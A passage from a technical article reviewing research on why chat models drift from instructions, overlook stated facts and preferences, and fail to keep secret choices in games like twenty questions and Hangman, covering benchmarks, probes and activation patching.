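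Li and colleagues then tracked how much attention one head in a smaller LLaMA2 model gave to the system prompt. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. If the head had spread its attention evenly over all the text, the share would have fallen steadily as the text grew. They explain the pattern by proposing that a model's own words tend to stay close to the prompt in the space of hidden states, while a user's words introduce new directions. But Xiang found in a preliminary run that influence faded about as fast over text the model had written as over human text. The two results are hard to compare because Li and colleagues measured a share of attention, while Xiang measured a difference in hidden states.

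The share of attention a token receives is also an unreliable measure of its influence. Xiang found that heads often put heavy weight on tokens that carry nothing specific to the prompt. Retrieval heads are a partial exception. In needle tests by Wu and colleagues, these heads attended to the hidden sentence when the model found the fact, and mostly to the first token when it made up an answer. But linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states, have detected information that a model had located but did not use.

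Li and colleagues said they had shown only that drift and falling attention occur together. They then raised the system prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4 per cent becomes 20 per cent. The change improved adherence but somewhat lowered scores on a general knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages worked better in later turns, but took up much of the context window. Extra attention to the prompt could reduce drift whatever its cause, so neither remedy establishes what causes the drift.

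These models are now several generations old. Xiang found mild drift over eight turns in a newer but much smaller one, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model. It wrote 90 per cent of its first reply in French and 81 to 87 per cent of later ones. A bonus on the instruction appeared to help, but with 32 conversations per condition the differences were not significant. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier models sometimes treated a new message as a new goal and lost track of earlier constraints. It describes GPT-6 Astra as better at this, but the announcement includes no score for drift.

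#### Keeping instructions separate

A more practical remedy is to store standing instructions separately from the rest of the conversation. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called REA that does this. A small classifier checks each user message for instructions that apply to all later replies, such as "Keep all future answers under 200 words", as opposed to single requests like "summarise this article in 200 words". REA then puts the lasting instructions at the start of every later input.

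The system handles the rest of the history by topic. It calculates how similar each new message is to each earlier reply. The model receives the full exchange if the similarity is high, or the user's words and a compressed version of the reply if it is moderate. The system leaves out exchanges with low similarity but keeps them in storage in case they are relevant to a later message.

Hong and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion parameters on conversations with a standing instruction:

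| Setup | Adherence score |
|---|---|
| Full history, no REA | 5.76 |
| Topic search, no separate instructions | 1.95 |
| Topic search with separate instructions | 8.18 |

The middle result shows the danger of searching by topic alone. An instruction to start every reply with the letter "o" doesn't resemble a question about sports, so the search leaves it out. The software itself causes this loss of context, much as it does when it fails to find the wheelchair user's message in a memory store.

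The rise from 5.76 to 8.18 is more relevant to fading, since the instruction was in the input both times. However, REA removed much of the old conversation as well as using a separate prefix. A version of REA that kept every earlier reply scored 6.63, and one that discarded them all scored 7.89, so shortening the history probably accounts for a good part of the gain. A shorter history dilutes the instruction less, and it also contains fewer replies that broke the instruction and that the model might imitate. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

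The system depends on its classifier, which found 89 per cent of the standing instructions in a separate test. About 38 per cent of the messages it flagged were not standing instructions, but those errors did less harm than missed instructions. The adherence score fell to about 2.0 when Hong and colleagues deliberately left out all the true instructions, but was still about 7.7 when they instead added one ordinary message to the prefix. Such a classifier should therefore keep borderline messages. Wang and colleagues' separate list of instructions, which protected them from compaction, rests on the same principle. Hong and colleagues tested their system only on models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters.

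## When the model has the fact but does not draw the inference

A model can have a statement in its input, repeat it correctly on request, and still write a reply that ignores it. The makers of Facebook's 2020 bots explained the question about pets in this way, but they ran no experiment to check. Later researchers have tested parts of the explanation on other models, and their results are easier to interpret if we break the dog case into steps. To avoid asking a dog owner what pets she has, a model must:

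1. find the sentence about the dog in the transcript;
2. connect "dog" with "pet";
3. connect that sentence with the question it might ask next, which the user has already answered;
4. make the question less likely than other replies.

Failure at step 1 is weak retrieval, and failure at any later step is a missing inference. The boundary is blurry because attention finds earlier text by matching hidden states. Before writing about pets, a model can find the earlier mention of the dog only if its hidden states for "dog" and "pet" are similar enough, so some of step 2 has to happen before step 1 can succeed.

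Step 4 requires a fine distinction. A dog owner may also have a cat, so "do you have any other pets?" is a reasonable question. The model has to make "do you have any pets?" unlikely without ruling out the version with "other".

### The pull of stock questions

A question is harder to suppress if the model produces it often. In 100 conversations, the 2.7-billion-parameter bot from 2020 wrote "do you have" 110 times, while humans wrote it 6 times in an equal number of utterances. The bot wrote "have any hobbies" 34 times and the humans never did. If each conversation had 14 messages, the bot wrote about 700, and roughly one in six contained "do you have". A version trained to avoid overused phrases still wrote "do you have" 60 times.

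A rough calculation shows how much the inference has to overcome:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times r_{\text{topic}} \times r_{\text{answered}}$$

Here $r_{\text{topic}}$ is the effect of a pet having come up, and $r_{\text{answered}}$ is the effect of the user having already answered the question. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the bot asks about pets 5 per cent of the time (odds of 1 to 19) and that mentioning a dog multiplies those odds by 4. If the model draws no inference, $r_{\text{answered}}$ is 1 and the probability rises to about 17 per cent. A dog owner is less likely to get the question than someone who never mentioned a pet only if the inference brings $r_{\text{answered}}$ below 1/4.

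The counts show a strong habit, but they don't show how many of the questions were redundant. The bots also tended to say they had a dog when a user mentioned one. The user's sentence clearly influenced those replies, but copying a topic requires none of the later steps.

### Facts that share no words with the question

*NOLIMA* (2025) tests the first two steps together. It is a needle-in-a-haystack test where the question and the hidden sentence share almost no words. In one example, the hidden sentence places a character called Yuki next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder question is about the state of Saxony, so the model must also use the fact that Dresden is in Saxony.

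The test covered twelve models with context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. They did well on short texts, so they had learned most of the links in training. At 32,000 tokens, ten of the twelve scored less than half their short-text scores. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3 to 69.7 per cent.

The results for Llama 3.3 70B at 32,000 tokens show most clearly how much accuracy drops without word overlap. The model answered 98.5 per cent of questions correctly when they asked for the hidden fact directly, 56.2 per cent when they required one link, and 25.9 per cent when they required two. The length was the same in all three cases, so length alone can't explain the difference.

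A wrong answer in this test could mean that the model never found the sentence, or that it found it but failed to connect it to the question. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts the test to distinguish these cases by requiring models to cite the supporting sentence as well as answer, in texts of up to a million characters. It concludes that the main difficulty is finding the sentence, not connecting it to the question.

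A technique for helping models find relevant text provides some support. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) uses the question to adjust how a model represents token positions, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on the test from 28.5 to 46.1 per cent. This can't teach a model where an opera house is, so the gain probably came from finding the sentence more often. Even so, the score at 32,000 tokens was only 29.1 per cent.

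These failures are hard to classify as either a failure to find the fact or a failure to draw the inference. The model would have found the sentence if the question had named the opera house, but it misses the sentence because it doesn't connect Saxony with the opera house. "Dog" and "pet" are much closer in meaning, so a large current model should rarely fail to find the sentence in the dog case. The user who has sold her car and wants to get soil home is a harder case, because a request about soil doesn't resemble a sentence about selling a car.

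### Length hurts even when models can recite the facts

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested models' ability to find text separately from their ability to use it. They split short problems into evidence and a question, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the two. In one run they asked the model to recite the evidence and question word for word, and in another to solve the problem.

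At 30,000 tokens, with essays added to the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without error, about as many as it did without the essays. But its accuracy in solving the problems fell by 24.2 per cent.

The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces, but accuracy still fell. In one example, the model had to find $x_3$ given $x_1 = 100$, $x_2 = x_1$ and $x_3 = x_2 + 46$. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it found every fact and wrote that $x_2$ equals 100, but three lines later it wrote that it did not have the value of $x_2$.

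Du and colleagues then blocked attention to the filler but kept the distance between the evidence and the question the same. Blocked tokens receive no weight, so they could not dilute attention. On a task of summing three variables from a list of fifty, Llama's score still fell from 97 to 47 per cent at 30,000 blocked tokens. They connect this to earlier findings that models handle some positions worse because of how training treats them.

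The experiment behind the "perfect retrieval" in the paper's title proves that the model could reach the evidence, but not that it did so while solving the problem. Asking a model to recite the evidence produces different queries from asking it to solve a problem, so a model that finds the text for one request may miss it for the other.

Du and colleagues propose a remedy that works in either case. They had the model recite the relevant facts, then gave it a fresh prompt containing only the recitation and the question. With inputs of 26,250 tokens, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on maths problems from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a separate test with documents.

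Larger models' scores also fell less to begin with. With 30,000 spaces added, GPT-4o scored 7 points lower on maths problems but still got every sum of variables right, and Gemini 2.0 did slightly better on the maths than without the spaces. The effect therefore varies with the model and the task. These results predate current models by more than a year.

### Preferences the user has already stated

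In conversation, users don't usually tell the model to look anything up. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests this situation with PrefEval, which pairs 1,000 preferences with later requests for which an ordinary answer would probably go against the preference. In the paper's opening example, a user says they dislike jazz and later asks for ideas for a trip to New Orleans, where many popular attractions involve jazz.

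Zhao and colleagues put unrelated turns from real chats between the user's preference and the request. They used Claude 3 Sonnet to judge the replies, and a manual check of 200 judgements found errors in 5 per cent. They also tried adding a reminder to consider the user's earlier preferences, without repeating them.

The table shows how often three models followed an explicit preference when a user asked for restaurant recommendations on a trip. Ten turns come to about 3,000 tokens and 300 turns to about 103,000.

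| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

Gemini's rise from 7 to 91 per cent is among the best evidence for the 2020 explanation. The preference was in the input both times, and the reminder added no information about it. Gemini could find and follow the preference, but usually didn't without a reminder that preferences mattered. The same is true of o1-preview over a much longer distance.

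The reminder does not completely isolate the inference. Because it mentions the user's preferences, attention can match it to the old statement, so it may help the model find that statement as well as apply it. At 300 turns the reminder did not help Claude or Gemini, which suggests that those models had trouble finding the preference at that distance. In a wider comparison of six models, inserting the earlier exchanges most similar to the request worked best for most of them, which also suggests weak retrieval.

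The models made different kinds of errors depending on the prompt. Without a reminder, they mostly erred by recommending things the user disliked, showing no awareness of the preference. When Zhao and colleagues prompted them to consider the preference, some replies acknowledged it and then went against it. In those cases, the model completed the first three steps and failed at the last. Prompting also led some models to invent preferences.

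Zhao and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B on its own replies, written with the reminder in place. The trained model followed preferences better without the reminder, on topics not in the training data, than it had with any of the prompting or search methods. Since it improved this much from its own replies, it probably already had most of the ability but tended not to use it without a reminder.

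### Short conversations and current models

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues' MultiChallenge, the source of the nut allergy and e-reader examples, removes most of the difficulty of length by using short conversations. Its 273 conversations average five turns and about 1,230 words. Of the conversations, 113 test what the paper calls inference memory, the use of details that the user mentioned earlier and only implies in the last message. Another 50 test self-coherence, consistency with the model's own earlier replies. When the test launched in January 2025, the best model averaged 41.4 per cent across the four categories.

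Judging the replies required the same inference that the models had missed. When Sirdeshmukh and colleagues gave a language model the whole conversation and asked it to judge the final reply, it agreed with human raters only 36 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 93 per cent when people wrote a specific question for each case, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contained nuts. The question writers had already connected the allergy with the recipes, so the judge only had to check the ingredients.

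Self-coherence scores are harder to interpret because the test doesn't distinguish between two causes of failure. When the e-reader user states confidently that the only step left is to choose a book, a model may agree because it has missed its own earlier instruction or because it tends to agree with users.

Scores have risen a great deal since the test's launch, and the best model scored about 82 per cent on inference memory in Gupta and Siegel's 2026 revision. That score is not exactly comparable with the earlier 41.4 per cent, because the revision changed the test and the earlier figure was an average over all four categories. But even the best model missed about 18 per cent of the implied connections, although conversations of this kind are short enough for any of the newer models to read in full. When a request specifies which reply to reproduce, GPT-6 Astra reproduces the right one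 almost every time from conversations hundreds of times longer.

#### Whether written reasoning closes the gap

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer have an advantage because they can write down steps 2 and 3 and read them back. For example, a model can write "the user has a dog, so she has already told me about a pet", and that sentence becomes recent text that affects the reply.

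Evidence suggests that step-by-step reasoning narrows the gap but does not close it. On PrefEval, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, followed 50 per cent of preferences after ten turns, compared with 7 per cent for the other two models, but this fell to 14 per cent after 300 turns. On the hardest questions in *NOLIMA*, step-by-step prompting helped Llama 3.3 70B, but most of the drop in accuracy at 32,000 tokens remained. The reasoning model o1 was almost perfect on short versions of those questions but scored about 31 per cent at 32,000 tokens.

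One likely reason is that reasoning starts from the latest message. If the user asks for dessert recipes, the model may reason at length about sugar and baking times without checking whether someone has an allergy. The reminder in PrefEval prompted that kind of check, and o1-preview then reached 98 per cent at both lengths. These reasoning models date from 2024, and the newer scores on MultiChallenge suggest that later ones more often check for relevant details without a reminder.

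### Reading the fact from inside the model

The tests so far infer what went wrong from the reply. Researchers can also look for the missing information in the model's hidden states with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on examples for which they know the answer. For a hidden state $h$, the probe computes a score for each possible answer $c$ and picks the highest:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \,(w_c \cdot h + b_c)$$

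Training fits the probe's weights $w_c$ and $b_c$ to the training examples and leaves the language model unchanged. If the probe then does much better than chance on new examples, the hidden state contains information about the answer in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Because a linear probe is simple, it is unlikely to have computed the answer itself.

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, gave models a list of 100 random codes, each paired with a value, and asked for the value of one code. They trained a separate probe for each layer to read the position of the correct pair from the hidden state of the prompt's last token. In every setting, the probe for at least one layer located the pair almost perfectly, even when the model gave the wrong value or replied that the code wasn't there. The researchers called this "know but don't tell".

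The paper also reports that models answered less accurately when the pair's location became clearest in a later layer, perhaps because too few layers remained to fetch the value. As the paper acknowledges, a model that has located a pair can't necessarily quote it, since it may not have copied the pair's content. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and date from 2024, so the result matters now mainly as the origin of the idea.

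#### Background sounds in a conversation

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can't They Remember?*, applied the same method to models that take audio input. In each test, the user's first spoken message had a background sound such as rain, a car horn or a dog. After several unrelated turns, the model answered a multiple-choice question about either what the sound was or what the user had said. From the shortest conversations (2 turns) to the longest (16 turns), Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent for sounds and from 92 to 84 per cent for spoken facts.

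The experimenters trained probes to identify the sound from ten possibilities, so guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time. In 16-turn conversations, a probe on layer 25 was right 70 per cent of the time. When the model answered wrongly, the probe was still right 48 per cent of the time. Much of the information was still present, though the lower figure suggests that some was weaker or missing when the model failed.

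Attention did not explain the failures. In the longest conversations, the model attended slightly more to the message with the sound than to the unrelated ones. Its attention was also no more scattered when it failed, with 90 per cent of it falling on an average of 10.15 turns in failed cases and 10.25 in successful ones.

#### What a probe cannot show

A probe shows that information is available in a hidden state, but the model may never use it. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) show in *What do your logits know?* that unused information is common. They gave models an image and asked whether it contained a certain object. Probes could read the colours, materials and number of the other objects from the hidden states with near-perfect accuracy, although the question concerned none of them. Finding "dog" in a hidden state is therefore weak evidence that the model was close to using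 it.

To find out whether information matters, an experimenter has to change it and see whether the answer changes. In activation patching, she saves a hidden state from one run of the model and puts it in place of the corresponding state in another. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, used this method to study why small models miscount letters. They measured how far a patch restored the model's preference for the correct answer:

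$$R = \frac{s_p - s_a}{s_o - s_a}$$

Each $s$ is the model's score for the original prompt's correct count minus its average score for the most likely wrong counts. The model gets $s_o$ on the original prompt, $s_a$ on an altered prompt with a different word or letter, and $s_p$ on the altered prompt with a hidden state copied in from the original run. A result of 1 means the patch fully restores the original score, and 0 means it has no effect. A negative result means the patched part works against the correct answer.

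Datta and colleagues found that the last layers lowered the probability of the correct count, even though probes could read it from earlier layers. The models did about as well as random guessing, and some answered "1" to almost everything. As in the stock question about pets, these models gave a default answer even though the information against it was present. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters and had to answer in a single token, so they could not spell out the word first.

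Xiao and colleagues ran a similar test on the background sounds. In conversations that Qwen2.5-Omni had got wrong, they replaced one late hidden state with the corresponding state from a successful conversation about the same sound. Accuracy rose from 13 to 75 per cent. A state from a successful conversation about a different sound gave 17 per cent, and one from another failed conversation about the same sound gave 22 per cent. Increasing attention to the first message raised accuracy by about 1 point, no more than increasing attention to a random stretch of text.

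They conclude that the model keeps the information in a form that its later layers can't use. The patch is good evidence that this late hidden state determines the answer. But a state from a successful conversation may already contain the answer "rain", in which case the patch supplies the result of the missing step and reveals little about why that step failed. The attention result also has wide margins of error, about 7 points in either direction, and the changes covered only some of the later layers. The model may instead have failed earlier, by not fetching the sound.

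### How much missing inference explains

The PrefEval results roughly separate the failures that a reminder prevents from those it doesn't. Without a reminder, Gemini 1.5 Pro went against the preference or gave no useful answer in 93 per cent of cases after ten turns. The reminder cut that rate by 84 percentage points. For o1-preview after 300 turns, it removed 84 of 86 points. The failures it prevented can't be due to loss of context or a general inability to find the text. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet after ten turns, the reminder removed only 38 of 93 points, and the remaining failures could come from weak retrieval or from not following the preference once found.

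Voice models provide an example of weak retrieval where no inference is involved. In *Does Your Voice Assistant Remember?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models direct questions about earlier turns and scored the answers out of five. Text models scored about 4, while the spoken answers of four openly available voice models scored between 2.0 and 2.8. The voice models did worse on what the user had said than on what the model had said, and they gave less attention to the relevant passage when it came from the user. A user who has to repeat her booking code to such a system has probably run into weak retrieval. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test with 452 spoken conversations, even leading voice models had substantial trouble staying consistent over long conversations.

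When a current model contradicts itself or seems to forget something in a short typed conversation, a missing inference is a more likely explanation than failed retrieval. These models find plainly requested facts even from very far back in the text, and their remaining errors are concentrated in cases where the user's message doesn't indicate which earlier statement matters. Weak retrieval becomes more likely as conversations grow longer, but often because the model has not drawn the inference that would lead it to look for the earlier statement.

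The 2020 explanation is therefore right about a large class of failures, though nobody has shown that it was right about the bots it described. The bot had 2.7 billion parameters and 128 tokens of history, so it may have failed to find the sentence about the dog, or the sentence may no longer have been in its history.

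## When the model never settled on an answer

Suppose a user asks a chat model to think of a number between 1 and 10 without revealing it, and the model replies that it has one in mind. If it wrote no number down, the transcript contains only the request and the model's claim to have chosen. When the user asks whether the number is 7, the model has no recorded choice to check, so it computes a reply from the transcript, and it does the same for the next guess. A model can therefore contradict itself about something it never settled on, even when the whole transcript is in its input.

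### Twenty questions without an object

Shanahan and colleagues explain this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. They argue that a chat model answering the questions makes up each answer to fit its earlier ones, without settling on an object at the start. A kettle and a violin are both still possible if the model has said that the object is not alive and is smaller than a car, and each further answer rules something out. They call the remaining possibilities a superposition, meaning a probability distribution over everything that fits the text so far.

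A player can check this if the application has a button for regenerating a reply. The player gives up and asks what the object was, and the model says a kettle. The player regenerates the reply, and the model says a violin. Both replies follow the same text, so the difference can only come from the random draw of tokens, and nothing before that point had determined the object. Shanahan and colleagues don't report how often the object changes. They add that the problem is easy to fix by having the model record an object in a monologue the user can't see, or in coded form in the visible chat.

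They apply the same idea to the character a chatbot plays. A chatbot is closer to an improviser, whose character becomes more definite as the scene goes on, than to an actor who studies a scripted part in advance.

This also explains many of the personal details that chatbots invent. The two-sentence personas of the 2020 Facebook bots left almost everything unspecified. Suppose a persona describes a nurse who likes hiking, and the user asks about brothers and sisters. The bot may say that it has two brothers, or that it is an only child. Either answer becomes true of the character only when the bot writes it. The answer is then part of the transcript, and the bot can contradict it for any of the reasons in the earlier sections.

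Invented details can also clash even when the bot hasn't lost or overlooked a sentence. The bot might say that it is 24 and, much later, that it has worked in hospitals for twenty years. Each answer is ordinary for a nurse. A person's age and career agree because both come from one life, but a bot has to check each new detail against all the earlier ones. The stay-at-home mom with no children, in the collection by Nie and colleagues, may be a contradiction of this kind.

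### Ten probabilities that must add up to one

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, turned the number game into a measurement. Suppose the model really does choose a number $X$ before the user asks anything, and answers honestly. It then says "yes" to "is it $i$?" exactly when $X = i$, so over many conversations

$$P(\text{yes} \mid i) = P(X = i)$$

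The number must equal one of the ten possibilities, which means that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid i) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} P(X = i) = 1$$

The model may pick some numbers more often than others. If it picks 7 in 60 per cent of conversations, the other nine numbers share the remaining 40 per cent. However, the rule assumes that the model chooses a number before the question is asked and that the choice doesn't depend on the question.

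Huang and colleagues asked about each of the ten numbers in 200 separate conversations, then added up the ten shares of "yes" answers. Of the 17 models, 11 had a sum of 0.05 or less, meaning they almost always said no. Seven of those never said "yes". Three models had sums between 0.2 and 0.65, and three between 0.98 and 1.2. The table gives o1-mini a sum of −0.005, which must be an error, since probabilities can't be negative. Neither size nor written reasoning reliably helped. Llama 3.1 had a sum of 0.98 with 8 billion parameters but 0.465 with 70 billion, and the reasoning model QwQ had a sum of 0.005.

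A sum near zero means that the model either hadn't settled on a number or didn't report its choice honestly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models answer "no" because a guess at a number between 1 and 10 is usually wrong. But a model that matched those odds exactly would answer "yes" to each number one time in ten, and its ten probabilities would add up to 1. It would pass the test without choosing a number, and it could answer "yes" to 3 and then to 8.

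The August 2024 version of GPT-4o shows that this is a practical problem. Its sum was 1.085, and with 200 conversations per number the sampling error is about 0.06, so the result is compatible with 1. Huang and colleagues then changed the range of numbers:

| Numbers from 1 to | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of "yes" shares | 0 | 2.18 | 1.6 | 0.92 | 2.03 | 1.09 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.005 |

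GPT-4o denied both numbers every time when it had only two to choose from, and it accepted more than two on average when it had three, so its good score with ten was a coincidence.

Most of the models that ever said "yes" said it most often to 7. When Huang and colleagues made GPT-4o's sampling much less random, it said "yes" to 7 in about 90 per cent of conversations and to 6 in about 9 per cent, for a sum of 0.985. A model that always said "yes" to 7 and never to any other number would have a sum of exactly 1 because of its default answer alone.

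### What happens when the model knows the object

Huang and colleagues also played a longer game in which the model is asked to think of an object and answer questions such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. They drew the questions at random from a list of 60 objects and five properties (volume, length, weight, density and hardness). The game ended after 250 questions, or earlier if no object could fit all the answers, for example because the model had said its object was heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat.

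GPT-4o contradicted itself after 74.55 questions on average and finished 13.5 per cent of 200 games. GPT-4o mini lasted 41.43 questions on average and finished none. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the models not having an object in mind. A player with an object in mind only has to compare each question with that object, but a model without one has to keep each answer consistent with all its earlier ones, which gets harder as the game goes on.

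They tested this explanation by giving GPT-4o the missing information:

| Extra information | Average questions before a contradiction | Games finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.55 | 13.5% |
| Correct rankings of the objects | 55.34 | 3.0% |
| The object, at every step | 68.33 | 21.0% |
| Both | 87.81 | 27.5% |

These results don't support such a strong conclusion. If the missing object were the main cause, supplying it should have prevented most of the contradictions, yet GPT-4o still failed in 79 per cent of games. The gain of 7.5 percentage points is also about the largest that chance could plausibly produce in 200 games.

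A rough calculation shows how much the object helped. If the model has the same chance $p$ of a fatal slip at every question, the share of games it finishes is

$$(1-p)^{250}$$

The shares in the table then correspond to slip rates of about 0.80 per cent with no extra information, 0.62 per cent with the object, and 0.51 per cent with the object and the rankings. Supplying the object removed about a fifth of the slips, and supplying both removed about a third.

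Many of the remaining slips probably come from the comparisons. The rankings include an elephant for weight but not for hardness. Even with its object identified as an elephant, a model still has to work out whether elephants are harder than bricks, and its answer may differ the next time a similar question comes up.

In a third experiment, based on a magic trick, the model had to think of four numbers and follow instructions to duplicate, move and remove them. Whatever the four numbers are, the last one left equals one that the model set aside earlier. Most models without written reasoning got a match in under 6 per cent of games, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got one in all 150. That score doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 had four numbers from the start, because any four numbers work, and a model can make them up when the final question arrives and work through the steps in its reasoning.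 Huang and colleagues also credit the written reasoning rather than a hidden memory.

### A hidden target that seems to move

A model can also give answers that never contradict each other while the object it would name keeps changing. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, using a guessing game with ten numbered candidates. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which candidate it had selected, so the question never appeared in the main game.

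GPT-4o named a different target than it had on the previous turn 43 per cent of the time when the candidates were numbers, and 23 per cent of the time when they were things such as animals. A judge model still found no contradictions in its answers. In one example, the target changes from a polar bear to a panda, and every answer fits both animals. Luo and colleagues set GPT-4o to pick its most likely token each time, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes. Other models changed targets and also contradicted themselves. DeepSeek-V3.1 openly contradicted itself in 81 per cent of its number games.

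Luo and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-14B to hold its target steady. One part of the training penalised the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t \,\|\, P_{\text{initial}}) = \sum_e P_t(e) \log \frac{P_t(e)}{P_{\text{initial}}(e)}$$

Here $P_t(e)$ is the probability that the model names candidate $e$ at turn $t$, and $P_{\text{initial}}$ is the distribution when the model was first asked. The other part was cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a model to reproduce given answers.

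| Training | Turns on which the target changed | Games with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 100% |
| Cross-entropy only | 31.6% | 14.3% |
| KL only | 14.0% | 100% |
| Both | 14.5% | 95.2% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty makes the model more persistent. The model's reported target did become steadier, but the model still contradicted itself in every game. Training with cross-entropy alone barely steadied the target but removed most of the contradictions. If the model had based its answers on the target it reported, a steadier target should have led to fewer contradictions.

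The percentages are consistent with samples of only about 21 games, which is a reason for caution. The paper is also inconsistent about the last column. Its formula counts games without a contradiction, but its discussion and "lower is better" label treat the number as the share of games with one. The table here follows the discussion.

#### Whether there was a target to begin with

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) objects that a model's later report of a choice doesn't prove that it made the choice earlier, and calls the mistake of assuming it does "deferred commitment". The question "which one did you select?" adds new text to the input, and the answer shows what the model favours after reading that text. If the answer changes between turns, the model may be responding to a longer transcript and may have had no earlier belief to abandon.

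We can make his argument exact by running the same game many times with no randomness until the final question, then sampling the last reply. Every run has the same transcript up to that point, and therefore the same hidden states. If one run then produces 3 and another produces 8, the difference arose in the last reply, and neither number was chosen earlier in its run.

Shkolnikov tested this on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He showed each model ten options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked for the choice, the answers spread over all ten. When he put a secret choice into the model's input, the model gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability. In another version, he let the model draw an option at random and added the result to the transcript. The model's later preference matched that result in about 99 per cent of cases. Repeated questions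 produced drift like that found by Luo and colleagues when no choice was recorded, but almost none when the input contained one.

This is strong evidence that the models could keep to a choice but hadn't made one. It doesn't show that their hidden states were neutral, because a model might favour 7 in every run as soon as it reads the instruction. Shkolnikov accepts that models can hold such information internally, but argues that asking a model can't establish that it does.

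A preference can certainly exist before it appears in the text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters work out, for example, whether the sum of four numbers was even, and give its verdict at the end of a five-line reply. At each token before the verdict, they computed how strongly the model favoured one answer:

$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

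The preference counted as settled once $\delta$ was at least 2 in either direction, a probability of about 88 per cent for one answer, and the same answer stayed ahead until the verdict appeared. On average, it settled 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, depending on the task. The preference matched the answer the model went on to write, even when that answer was wrong.

In these tasks, the numbers in the prompt determined the answer, so the model could work it out again at any later point. Nothing in the prompt determines a secret number, so if the model picks one at random, it can keep that number only if it is recorded somewhere.

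### Hangman

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tried to prove that a chat model can't hold a secret. In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses letters. After each guess, the host shows where the letter occurs or says it isn't in the word.

Let $H_{t-1}$ be the transcript before turn $t$ and $x_t$ the player's new message. An ordinary chat model draws its reply $y_t$ from a distribution that depends on these alone:

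$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Let $R(s, H_{t-1}, x_t)$ be the correct reply under the rules of the game when the secret word is $s$. Baldelli and colleagues define two properties a host should have. Hidden-state consistency means that, for some fixed word $s$, every reply equals $R(s, H_{t-1}, x_t)$. Public underdetermination means that at least one other word also fits the transcript, until the rules leave only one. They prove that no model working only from the public transcript can guarantee both.

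The proof uses a transcript that fits two words. Suppose the player has guessed N, E and T, and the board shows three blanks followed by "net", so the word could be "planet" or "magnet". The player now guesses P. If the secret is "planet", the host must reveal a P, and if it is "magnet", the host must say there is none. But the transcript is the same in both cases, so the model has the same distribution over replies and can't be certain to answer correctly in both.

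#### Where the proof goes wrong

The theorem is false as stated. Its proof assumes that either word could be the secret behind the same transcript, which isn't true of a model that always plays "planet". Each of that model's replies is correct for "planet", so it satisfies hidden-state consistency. A player looking at the board can't rule out "magnet", so the model also satisfies public underdetermination. Yet it needs no private memory, because it uses the same word in every game.

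A model could even vary its word from game to game by counting the letters in the player's first message and using the total to pick from a fixed list. The message stays in the transcript, so the model can repeat the calculation on every turn and get the same word. A player who knew the method could work out the secret, but the definition requires only that the rules of the game not reveal it.

The argument does prove the narrower claim that a model that sees only the transcript can't play correctly for every possible secret if someone chooses the secret independently of the transcript. The limit therefore applies to choices made at random and not recorded anywhere, which is still how most people would expect a host to play.

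#### Copies of the same game

The experiments don't depend on the theorem. Baldelli and colleagues let a program guess for four turns, then continued copies of the same transcript with different questions. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates all fitted the board and included the revealed word. A model passed if it accepted the revealed word and rejected the other four.

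They also ran a medical version in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and a student asks about symptoms. Each score in the table is the percentage of 50 games that the model passed.

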